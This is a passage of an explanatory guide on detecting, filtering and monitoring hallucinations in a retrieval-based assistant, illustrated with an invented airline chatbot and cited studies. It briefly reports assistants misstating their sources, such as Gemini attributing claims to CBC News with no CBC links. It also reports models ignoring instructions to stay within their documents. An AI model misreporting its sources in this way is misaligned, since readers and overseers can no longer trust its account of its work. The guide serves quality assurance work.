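Removing a bad citation can hide an error without correcting it. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software wrote the statement first, added citations afterwards and left out cases marked as overruled. If the airline's software deleted links to expired pages this way, the passenger would still read "10 kilograms" but lose the link that might have revealed the mistake. The software should exclude expired pages before the model writes the answer.

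### Instructions and limits on the subject

Developers also give an assistant system instructions, which the model receives before every conversation. The airline's instructions might tell it to answer only from the passages provided, to say when they don't contain the answer and to state every condition that applies. Instructions are quick and easy to change, but they are part of the model's input, and nothing forces the model to follow them. In the earlier test on Singapore's public policies, GPT-4o often answered questions that its documents didn't cover, despite a strict instruction to rely on them.

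Models can also appear to follow an instruction without doing so. The broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". Asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini presented a list of causes "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC. Journalists found false or uncheckable statements about sources in 54% of Gemini's responses and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The same instruction can work well with one model and badly with another, so the airline should repeat its tests when it changes models.

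An instruction to rely on certain documents can create a new kind of error if the model treats missing information as an answer. When Georgia's public broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The airline's assistant might similarly tell a passenger that surfboards are forbidden because no page mentions them. The instructions should distinguish "our rules forbid this" from "I found no rule about this", and the test set should include both cases.

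Many organizations restrict an assistant to one subject, through its instructions or with separate software that rejects other questions. Limiting the documents it can search has a similar effect, but doesn't necessarily make the remaining answers more reliable. Ask Practical Law AI drew only on articles by its publisher's lawyers, which helps explain why 62% of its answers were incomplete. It still hallucinated as often as Lexis+ AI, which searched a far larger collection.

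Narrowing the search within the subject may be more useful. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes chatbots that presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An airline's chatbot can confuse domestic and international baggage rules in the same way. If the passenger has signed in, software can take the route and date from the booking and search only the pages that apply to that trip.

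Magesh and colleagues note that a longer answer has more chances to include something false. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and one with ten has about a 10% chance. But a model instructed to be brief may omit the condition on a refund, so the airline should measure omissions before and after it shortens the answers.

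### Constrained decoding

If the assistant's answer feeds into another program, such as a booking system, that program needs named fields in a fixed layout. A common layout is JSON, a text format for data. A model that receives an instruction to write JSON may still leave out a bracket, and the other program may then reject the whole answer. Constrained decoding prevents this by controlling the choice of each token:

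1. The model calculates its probabilities for the next token as usual.
2. Software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid result and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
3. The software scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%, and picks a token.

The output will fit the format as long as the model can finish within its length limit. This would have helped in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, where 9% of the errors were answers that contained the right information in a form the scoring software couldn't read.

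The format doesn't make the content true, however. The invented assistant could produce this:

`{"item": "cabin bag", "limit_kg": 10, "source": "baggage page"}`

The output would pass any format check because every field is present, the limit is a number and the source is a real page. But the number is wrong, since the actual limit is 8.

A badly designed format can even cause a false answer. Suppose the limit field accepts only a number. When the model reaches it, the most likely continuation is "not stated", with a probability of 55%, followed by 10 with 30% and 8 with 15%. The software rules out the words, so the probability of 10 rises to 30 ÷ 45, or 67%, and that of 8 rises to 33%. The model would probably have written "not stated", but now it has to give a number, which is probably wrong. The airline can avoid this by allowing "not stated" as a value.

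Structured formats are critical for reducing hallucination where they can list every permitted value. Shoeibi and colleagues make this claim about structured formats in general, which is too strong. In the European test, several assistants produced convincing links to pages that didn't exist. If the source field accepts only pages the search has just fetched, the assistant can't invent one, though it can still choose the wrong one.

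### Whether strict formats make models reason worse

Early evidence suggested that models reason worse when they have to answer in a fixed format. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared answers in formats such as JSON with free text. The decline in reasoning was significant, and it was generally larger with stricter formats.

Two later studies explained the loss differently. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that requiring a format worsened reasoning and writing in every tested open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), while recent closed models showed little loss. Most of the loss came from asking for the format in the prompt, and constrained decoding added little. If that is right, a developer who avoids constrained decoding but still asks for JSON gives up the guaranteed layout for almost no improvement in quality.

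*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the loss to timing. A model does worse when it has to fill in fields before it has finished reasoning, and it recovers when it can reason freely first. This was true of four ways of obtaining structured output, including plain instructions and forced function calls, in which the model must reply by filling in another program's inputs. The loss was large in weaker models and absent in those with spare capacity. The experiments covered only mathematical tasks and did not test constrained decoding, so only *The Format Tax* supports the finding that constrained decoding itself does little harm.

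Both studies recommend letting the model reason before it fills in the format. Suppose a passenger booked on Monday for a flight on Friday and wants to cancel on Tuesday morning. The passenger is within 24 hours of booking but booked less than a week before departure, so cancellation isn't free. If the output has to begin with a field for "free cancellation: yes or no", the model must answer before checking both conditions. The airline could have the model work through the conditions in ordinary text and then fill in the field, either in the same response or in a second step. A second step takes longer and can introduce copying errors, so testers should score the completed form, not the reasoning before it.

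Looking up a baggage limit takes little reasoning, so a fixed format is unlikely to do much harm to those answers. For refunds, the airline can run the same test questions with and without the format and count the wrong decisions in each case. It should repeat the comparison if it moves to a smaller, cheaper model, which may have less capacity to reason while following the format.

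## Holding back doubtful answers and sending them to people

Better documents and clearer instructions reduce false answers, but some remain. The invented airline can still try to stop these after the model finishes an answer and before the passenger reads it. Software scores each answer for doubt, and the airline holds back those that score above a threshold. This works with any model, including one that developers never trained to say "I don't know".

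### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn this into a score:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with the usual randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. Another model sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "It's free" and "There is no charge" count as one answer.
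3. Software works out the share *p* of the answers in each group and adds up −*p* × ln *p* over the groups, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The result is the semantic entropy. Suppose a passenger asks the airline's assistant what it costs to bring skis, and the correct fee is $50.

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine say $50, one says $80 | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
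| Four say $50, three say $80, three say free | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) | 1.09 |
| All ten say $80 | −(1 ln 1) | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the airline would hold back the answer in the second row and send the other two. But the last answer is false, even though it has the best possible score. A model that reads the outdated baggage page will likewise give 10 kilograms every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. They designed it for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite, errors that persist through every rewording.

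The sorting can also go wrong. In one of their examples, a model sometimes gave a launch date as "1 October 1998" and sometimes as "1998". The software treated these as different answers, so a correct answer looked doubtful. The method also needs ten extra answers for each one it checks, so the airline would have to generate 100,000 extra answers a day to check 10,000.

### How well the detectors work

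Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random false answer as more doubtful than a random correct one. Random guessing would score 50%. Farquhar and colleagues reported 79% for semantic entropy, averaged over several question sets and models, against 69% for a measure that didn't group answers by meaning. However, the airline's assistant always has passages to work from, while this study withheld the passages that came with some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes with them.

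Later tests are less favorable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of scores across the models for four of the detectors.

| Detector | What it uses | Question answering | Answering from retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 62–68% | 60–68% |
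| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | 59–66% | 51–61% |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 67–76% | 62–74% |
| SAPLMA | The model's internal states and labeled examples | 74–81% | 70–78% |

On retrieved documents, semantic entropy did worse than asking the model how confident it was, for three of the four models. The percentages are rough, because Li and colleagues sampled five answers instead of ten and had a small model label them as true or false. SAPLMA did best of these four methods, but it uses the model's internal states, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see.

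*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that such a company could use. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 48% and 62% on seven sets of questions. The scores were low mainly because of the problem in the last row of the ski example. Depending on the set, all the sampled answers fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions a model got wrong.

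Their way of grouping answers may have made this worse. They compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers also used in document search, and two sentences that differ only in a figure can have very similar embeddings. In one example, the correct date was December 15, 2022, and the model got only the year wrong. Token probabilities can help, since a model may give one digit a low probability even when the rest of the sentence has high probabilities. The best of their 13 methods scored between 67% and 81% on GPT-5.4, but which method was best depended on the questions.

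A classifier that combined both kinds of evidence was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons and usually close to the best in the others. It needs labeled examples from the organization's own work. The airline can fit the classifier on some of its 3,000 scored test answers and measure accuracy on the rest.

### Checking answers against the passages

A grounding checker compares every live answer with the retrieved passages, as testers do before release. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), some commercial checkers return only a score for the whole answer, while others mark the suspicious words. The paper's own system also links each claim to evidence in the passages, which is the most useful output for a person deciding what to do with the answer.

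As in testing, a checker would catch the unsupported pushchair answer but pass the outdated 10-kilogram limit. It would also pass the refund answer that omits the one-week condition, because everything that answer says is in the passages.

*HalluGuard* (2025) reports the balanced accuracy of models used as checkers, measured on a collection of answers that people had checked against documents. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims a checker catches and the share of supported claims it passes. Qwen3-32B, a general model, scored 77.6%, and MiniCheck-7B, a specialized model less than a quarter of its size, scored 77.4%.

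Much higher figures often come from easier tests. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a checker on a benchmark whose errors another model had been told to write. It reached an F1 score of 99.6%, but the same kind of checker reached only 66% to 67% on errors that models had made naturally. An airline buying a checker should therefore ask where the errors in the vendor's test came from.

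Their simplest method, a judge model with a careful prompt, did about as well as the others. On their own benchmark it caught 82% of the hallucinated answers, and 60% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Those figures and its overall accuracy imply that it also flagged about 29% of the answers that were not hallucinated. It did worse on long documents, where its F1 score fell from about 72% to 62%. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, and the questions were likely to produce errors. A current model may well do better on routine baggage questions.

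### Deleting claims to reach a target

All these detectors produce scores, and somebody has to choose the threshold. Conformal methods set it from data so that a stated share of answers will contain no false claim. They delete doubtful claims and keep the rest of the answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do it this way:

1. They collect answers to a set of calibration questions, split them into claims, score each claim for confidence and have people check which claims are true.
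2. For each question, they find the lowest cutoff that leaves only true claims.
3. They sort these cutoffs and choose one that is high enough for the target share of the questions.
4. For each new answer, software deletes the claims below the chosen cutoff and joins up the rest.

With *n* calibration questions and a permitted error rate of α, the cutoff is number (*n* + 1)(1 − α) in the sorted list, rounded up. For 99 questions and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th lowest value, since 100 × 0.9 = 90. At least 90% of the filtered answers should then be free of false claims. For an error rate of 1%, the airline's limit, the cutoff is the 99th and last value, so the one question that needs the highest cutoff determines it for all answers.

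Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on GPT-4. The share of fully correct answers rose from 30% to 80% for short biographies and from 78% to 93% for questions people had typed into a search engine. The method kept most of the claims in the answers.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration questions together with the new ones would make no statistical difference. At the airline, a new fare season, a strike or a change of model could each break this assumption. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so an overall rate of 90% could include 95% on baggage questions and a much lower rate on visa questions.

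Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They gave models reference texts that contained the answer, so failed searches could not affect the results. When they set the cutoff using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Adding plausible false claims to the answers sharply lowered that share. Adding enough false claims to those used to set the cutoff brought the share back to the target, but the stricter cutoff then removed every claim from many more answers.

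An empty answer counts as free of errors, so a method can meet a high target partly by returning empty answers. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough to answer the question. They also found that small models that only judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat large language models as scorers, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

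Deleting claims can also make an answer misleading. If the software removes the one-week condition and keeps "you may cancel free of charge within 24 hours", the result is the same incomplete answer that cost a passenger the fare. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses a related problem in chains of reasoning by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. For refunds, the airline would do better to hold back the whole answer than to send part of it.

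### What holding back costs the airline

Suppose the invented airline installs a detector that catches 75% of false answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is 82.5%, somewhat better than that of the checkers in *HalluGuard*. Each day it holds back 300 of the 400 false answers and 960 of the 9,600 correct ones, 1,260 in total. Of the 8,740 answers that go out, 100 are false. That is 1.1%, so the airline still misses its pass mark of 1%.

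The table compares this detector with some alternatives. The last row uses the rates of the judge model that Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested.

| Share of false answers caught | Share of correct answers flagged | Held back | Sent out | False answers sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | 1,260 | 8,740 | 100 (1.14%) |
| 75% | 0% | 300 | 9,700 | 100 (1.03%) |
| 80% | 10% | 1,280 | 8,720 | 80 (0.92%) |
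| 82% | 29% | 3,112 | 6,888 | 72 (1.05%) |

The airline would pass if it caught another 20 false answers a day, but not if it only eliminated every false alarm. It can catch more false answers by lowering the threshold, but that also flags more correct ones, and in the last row nearly a third of passengers get no immediate reply.

Fixing the documents first is cheaper. If the airline halved its search failures, about 2.5% of answers would be false before any filtering. The original detector would then let through 8,837 answers, of which about 62, or 0.7%, would be false. This assumes that the detector catches the remaining errors as easily as the old ones, which is unlikely for errors that come from outdated pages.

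Instead of sending a held answer to an employee, the assistant can search again with different words, or say that it isn't sure and link to the relevant page. For visas, the airline might skip the detector and send every question to staff, because a detector that misses a quarter of false answers isn't reliable enough to decide which answers customers see. If one question in a hundred is about visas, staff would get 100 a day.

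### What reviewers miss

If the airline sends all 1,260 held answers to staff and each takes three minutes, the work would take 63 hours a day, or about eight people working full shifts. The queue would be longest on stormy nights, when passengers most urgently need answers.

Reviewers also let some false answers through. If they were perfect, all 10,000 passengers would get an answer, and only the 100 false answers that the detector missed would remain, a rate of 1%. If they overlooked one in five of the 300 false answers sent to them, 60 more would reach passengers, raising the rate to 1.6%. That is higher than the 1.1% the airline would have if it left the held questions unanswered, although more passengers would get help.

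Missing one in five is a realistic estimate. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues gave 18 people two rounds of training in comparing answers with source texts. They were right about 77% of the time when working alone, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. For their benchmark, the researchers collected up to six opinions on an answer. No airline will do that for a question about skis, but having two people review an answer about visas would be reasonable.

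Those annotators only had to check answers. The airline's reviewers would have a queue of answers, about three quarters of them correct, so approving one without checking it would usually be right. They would also see a fluent draft before forming their own view, and experiments suggest that this affects people's judgment. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than those who didn't.

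In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti and colleagues had people research products with either an ordinary search engine or a tool based on a language model. The two groups chose about equally well when the tool's information was right. When it was wrong, the tool's users relied on it too much and chose worse.

Such results don't make clear where people go wrong. Analysis Group (2026), a consultancy, describes a research review by two of its affiliates and an academic colleague, who say that studies often confuse skepticism, verification and reliance. A passenger may suspect that an answer is wrong but not check it, or may check it against the same outdated page and then rely on it. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" addresses only skepticism. An airline reviewer who rightly doubts "10 kilograms" still needs access to the current rule and,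 preferably, a phone number for the person responsible for it.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Reviewers can work faster if the software shows them where to look. GPT-Legal, the Singapore tool mentioned earlier that summarizes court judgments, does this. IMDA's *Legal research to become more efficient with new large language model contextualised* (2024) announced that the tool would flag parts of a summary with weak support in the judgment and give each summary an accuracy score. According to IMDA's testing guide, the version in use also highlights names and other entities that appear in the summary but not in the judgment. A mismatch isn't always an error, since a summary may give a person's initials where the judgment has the full name.

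Readers can also display the paragraphs of the judgment that match each part of the summary. On LawNet, the research service that carries more than 15,000 of these summaries, they have to press a button to see them, so the feature helps only readers who already intend to check.

The human evaluators who checked the summaries before release also judged whether the highlighting was correct. That is a sensible test, but it doesn't establish that lawyers catch more errors with the highlighting than without it, and IMDA reports no measurement of this. The best evidence comes from the product-search experiment, in which Spatharioti and colleagues showed some participants colored highlighting on statements that might be wrong. Those participants spotted incorrect information substantially more often and made better decisions.

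The danger of highlighting is that the rest of the text looks safe. If the airline's detector misses a quarter of false answers, some of the unmarked claims reviewers read will be false. The airline could test for this by planting a few unhighlighted false claims in the review queue each week and counting how many the staff catch. It would have to remove the planted claims before any answer went out.

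In law, marking unsupported statements is also not enough, because a summary of an overruled judgment could be faithful to the judgment throughout and contain nothing to highlight. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes a test of LawNet's separate question-answering tool, which has to account for newer decisions that supersede older cases. Resaro concluded that testers had to assess correctness, support in the sources, citations and completeness together.

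### Two reports with invented references

In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on a system that penalizes welfare recipients. The report, produced under a contract worth about A$440,000, cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the government had published the report. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that its team had used a language model. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

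South Africa's government had a similar embarrassment in 2026, when it withdrew its draft national AI policy after people found AI-generated references in it that nobody could verify (Malinga, 2026, *‘Cognitive surrender’ fuels AI hallucinations*).

An invented reference is one of the easiest kinds of false content to catch, because a reviewer only has to look for the work and needs no knowledge of welfare law or AI policy. In both cases, a document passed through a large organization without anyone checking every reference, or without anyone acting on the result. More reviewers might not have helped, since each may assume that someone else has opened the links.

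Malinga reports that Willy Seyama has found 59 prominent cases of such failures worldwide. Of the 29 from 2025, 14 were in the legal sector. This may reflect closer checking rather than unusual carelessness, since opponents and judges look up lawyers' citations and most documents have no such readers. Seyama is developing a product that checks AI-written text, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. He advises people to have the AI tool review its own output. That may catch some slips, but a model that repeatedly gives the same false answer could easily approve it when reviewing.

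A better rule specifies who checks and what they check. Singapore Law Watch reports that lawyers at Drew & Napier, a Singapore law firm, must verify the facts and the law in any AI output before relying on it. They also tell the supervising partner when they intend to use an AI tool, and the partner decides how much review the work needs. The airline could similarly put a named person in charge of the visa rules, who would approve every held answer about them, and leave held answers about skis to ordinary call center staff.

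## Checking the system after release

Staff who review held answers see only the ones a detector flagged, so they can't judge whether the assistant as a whole still meets its pass mark. Suppose the invented airline has repaired its documents and search, and released the assistant after it passed its test. The result describes the assistant as it was that week, and becomes less reliable with changes in the questions, documents or model, which engineers call drift.

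### Why a passed test expires

Passengers start asking new questions. If a rival airline goes bankrupt one morning, hundreds of people may ask by evening whether the invented airline accepts the rival's tickets. Neither the 3,000 test questions nor the documents cover this.

The documents an assistant reads also change, and an assistant that searches the open web depends on pages that strangers write. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a polling firm, Wedgewood Polls, that appeared in June 2026 and admitted on October 20 that it had been fabricating data. Major poll aggregators had used its numbers, and the firm appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 US election races. A chatbot that passed a test in May could have repeated an invented poll in September without any change to its software. The airline's assistant reads only the airline's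 own pages, but one careless edit to the baggage page would also make it give wrong answers.

Finally, suppliers update their models. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) describes a study that put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models and collected over 16 million responses. The responses shifted along with model updates and campaign events. According to Fortune (2025), after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every adjective except "incompetent". The researchers warn that the events did not necessarily cause the shifts.

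The airline will have the same difficulty if its supplier updates the model in the week that a new fare season starts. It can separate the effects of the two changes by asking the same test questions every week with both its live documents and a frozen copy. If the answers get worse with the frozen copy, the model or the software around it has changed. If they get worse only with the live documents, someone should look at the latest edits.

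### The monitoring cycle

A fixed set of questions can't reveal how the assistant handles new ones, so the airline also has to check live answers. It repeats these steps every week:

1. Draw a random sample of the answers that passengers received.
2. Have staff grade them against the rules in force at the check-in desk, not against the assistant's documents.
3. Compare the share of false answers with the pass mark.
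4. If there are too many, find out what the false answers have in common.
5. Correct the fault, restrict the assistant or withdraw it.
6. Add the failure to the test set.

The sample has to be random because complaints come mostly from people who noticed a problem, and using software to sort them by sentiment doesn't change that. The airline should also record how many questions the assistant declined. Otherwise the error rate could fall simply because the assistant was declining more questions.

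Suppose the staff grade 800 answers in the eighth week and find 15 false ones, or 1.9%. Nine concern flights that a partner airline has operated since the start of the month. The search returns the invented airline's own baggage page, which doesn't apply to those flights. The other six, 0.75% of the answers, have nothing in common, so the assistant hasn't become worse in general.

That afternoon, the airline restricts the assistant. Software recognizes questions about partner flights and replies with a link to the partner's rules. Over the next few days, the staff add the partner's pages, test the assistant on them and lift the restriction. They then write 20 differently worded questions about partner flights for the test set, because an assistant can learn to handle one sentence and still fail on a similar one.

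The airline should keep these additions separate from the questions it uses to estimate the error rate. A test set that grows by collecting past failures becomes harder every month, and the assistant's score will fall even if passengers get better answers.

### How many answers to grade

The airline allows 1% of answers to contain a material false claim, and it wants to notice if the rate doubles to 2%. It has to accept two kinds of mistake. It might raise an alarm when the rate is still 1%, and it limits the chance of that to 5%. It might also miss a real rise, so it asks for an 80% chance of noticing one, which statisticians call 80% power. The usual formula for the number of answers is

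*n* = ((1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀))²

where *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% limit for a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise, and 0.842 comes from the 80% power. For 1% and 2%, this gives

((1.645 × 0.0995 + 0.842 × 0.14) ÷ 0.01)² = 28.15² ≈ 792

so the airline needs about 800 graded answers. It would expect eight false ones at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If it raises an alarm at 13 or more, it has an 81% chance of noticing the rise. The chance of a false alarm is about 6%, slightly above the limit, because the airline can't set its alarm at a fraction of an answer.

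Weekly checks would therefore produce about three false alarms a year. They would miss a real rise two weeks in a row only about 4% of the time, but each week with a false-answer rate of 2% produces 700 more false answers than the airline had accepted.

Smaller changes take far more work. The table assumes three minutes to grade an answer, and the last column is for a small company whose assistant answers 20 questions a day. (The first row is an exact calculation, since the formula is unreliable for such small numbers.)

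| Rise in false answers | Answers to grade | Working time | Time to collect them at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | about 110 | 5.5 hours | 6 days |
| 1% to 2% | about 800 | 40 hours | 40 days |
| 1% to 1.5% | about 2,800 | 140 hours | 140 days |

The small company can't notice a change sooner, because its assistant hasn't yet given enough answers to check. However, in the 40 days it takes to notice that the rate of false answers has doubled, the assistant will have given only about eight more false answers than it would have at the old rate. Instead of estimating a rate, the company would do better to spend an hour a day reading all 20 answers and fixing any problems it finds.

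A large company can have a judge model read every answer. The judge described earlier flags 80% of false answers and 5% of sound ones. Of 10,000 answers a day, it would flag about 575 if 1% were false and 650 if 2% were. The airline would have a better than 90% chance of noticing that difference in a single day.

But if passengers start asking harder questions and the judge begins to flag 6% of sound answers, that adds 99 flags a day with no increase in false answers. Without an answer key for live questions, the judge would also miss errors copied from an outdated page. A jump in flags is a good reason for staff to grade a sample by hand that day, but it doesn't by itself show that false answers have increased.

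#### Rare and severe errors

About 100 of the airline's daily questions concern visas and passports. If the assistant gets one in 1,000 of these wrong, it makes one such error every ten days. A weekly sample of 800 covers about 1% of all answers, so it will almost certainly miss an error that prevents a family from boarding.

The airline can have staff grade every visa answer, which takes five hours a day. This would catch most of the errors, though a passenger may read one before the staff do. Even with every answer graded, it would take about 8,000 answers, or 80 days, to notice that the error rate had doubled to two in 1,000. Because these errors are severe, the airline should start an investigation after one confirmed false visa answer instead of waiting for the rate to change, just as one false visa answer in the tests blocks release.

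### What NIST heard from practitioners

The parts of this cycle come from ordinary quality control, and no standards body has validated it for language models. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that practitioners agree that monitoring is needed but lack trusted methods for it. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants from government, companies and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted what people had said and written into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table are for the invented airline.

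| Category | What the airline might check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether answers about baggage and refunds are still right |
| Operational | Whether the assistant still responds quickly on a stormy night |
| Human factors | Whether passengers understand the answers and how they act on them |
| Security | Whether someone can trick it into revealing another person's booking |
| Compliance | Whether it keeps to the law and to the supplier's terms of use |
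| Large-scale impacts | Whether it leaves some groups of travelers worse off |

The lack of guidelines and standards affects all six. Participants complained that it is often unclear what to monitor and how, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. They also did not know where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Each public incident database uses its own criteria, and participants thought the incidents people track depend too much on news coverage.

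The report collects opinions and doesn't test any method, so the airline can't use it to decide which tool to buy. Its review of papers also stops in June 2025, and some of the gaps may have narrowed since.

#### Functionality

Participants seemed fairly sure what to measure for functionality but wanted better ways to measure it. The main barrier is the lack of reliable correct answers to grade against. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes such answers as often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is live. At the airline they are mostly delayed. The agent who weighs a 10-kilogram bag next Thursday will learn that the assistant's answer last week was false, but the assistant's team will find out only if someone asks check-in staff to tell them.

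Participants also wanted baselines, which are records of a system's initial performance, and agreed limits on how far performance may change before someone has to act. The airline has both because it set a pass mark before release. Its test result is the baseline, and its alarm at 13 false answers is the limit. A team that launched because of a good demonstration would have nothing to compare later results with.

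Other difficulties were detecting drift, tracking performance over long periods and comparing models in live use. To compare models, the airline could send a day's real questions to both the current model and a new one, show passengers only the current model's answers, and have staff grade both sets.

#### Human factors

Participants raised a wider range of problems about people than about any other subject, and this subject took up a larger share of the workshops than of the papers. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected the subject.

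One gap is in tracking how people's behavior changes as they use a system. For example, a passenger who has received ten correct answers from an airline's system may stop opening the linked pages. A false answer will then do more harm than it would have at the start, even though the error rate is the same. To notice this, the airline would have to track how often people open the links, and participants thought that companies make too little use of such data.

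Companies also know little about who their users are. A participant pointed out that the risks would differ for children, doctors and people caring for the elderly. Nor can companies reliably tell from logs what users intended. Pop-up surveys are of limited help because people ignore them or answer only when they are unhappy.

### Reading other people's conversations

People who grade live answers have to read passengers' messages, which include details of illnesses and funerals as well as passport numbers. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that even after names are deleted, the times and details of activity can still identify a person. Removing more detail makes the records safer but less useful.

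For example, whether a passenger can cancel for a full refund depends on when they booked and when the flight leaves, so a grader needs that timing to judge the answer. The airline could have software replace the dates with intervals, such as "booked yesterday, flies in four days". It can also limit access to the sample to a few trained staff and delete it after grading, keeping only the result and a reworded question for the test set.

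Software can also read the conversations and report only totals. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% were requests that broke its election rules, which would be five conversations in a sample that size. Totals like these can show the airline whether its test questions still match what passengers ask, but not whether the answers were right.

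Grading 800 answers a week takes one full-time employee, and getting a second opinion on each answer takes another. Participants in NIST's workshops said that some organizations avoid monitoring because of the expense. The weekly run of fixed questions is cheap and involves no private messages, so a company that can afford only one kind of monitoring will be tempted to choose it. That company would miss questions outside the fixed set, such as the one about the bankrupt rival.

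### How the configuration changes the result

Outsiders also check systems after release, but they may not be testing what users see. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit that reported on the fake polls had a contractor, Dewey Digital, put common voter questions to seven AI platforms in the exact words that Google's autocomplete suggests. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

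In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics, such as deadlines and procedures, stated an outdated or inaccurate fact. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The error rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If all seven platforms gave equal numbers of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

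According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to connect to Claude. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version. If so, missing safeguards don't explain most of Claude's errors.

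The objection was still reasonable. In 2024, experts who had tested five models through developer interfaces noted in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots. The products were also changing during the autumn. OpenAI promised in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would display voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported a similar plan for Claude on October 15, so answers from early and late October may have come from products with different features. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so Copilot's error rate of a quarter may also be out of date.

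The right configuration to test depends on who will use it. Voters mostly use the web version, but the invented airline rents its model through a developer interface. A test of the web version could mislead the airline, because that version might include safeguards and data that the airline's assistant lacks.

A user's personal settings can also affect a model's answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment at Princeton in which 160 people asked the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with the memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two judge models rated each answer's political slant on a seven-point scale. The difference between answers with and without memory was about 0.1 points larger than the difference between two answers without memory. On average, the answers with memory leaned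 slightly toward the user's own party.

The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary, but a tester with a new account could not have found it. The comparison is worth copying because it accounts for ordinary variation between runs. If the airline's assistant begins to remember passengers' earlier trips, the airline should compare answers with and without that memory in the same way.

Grading rules can change a headline figure as much as the configuration does. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of responses to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, about twice the nonprofit's rate of 13.9%. But 16% of responses were only incomplete or unclear, and 12% were inaccurate or outdated, which is close to the nonprofit's rate. The two tests used different questions, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

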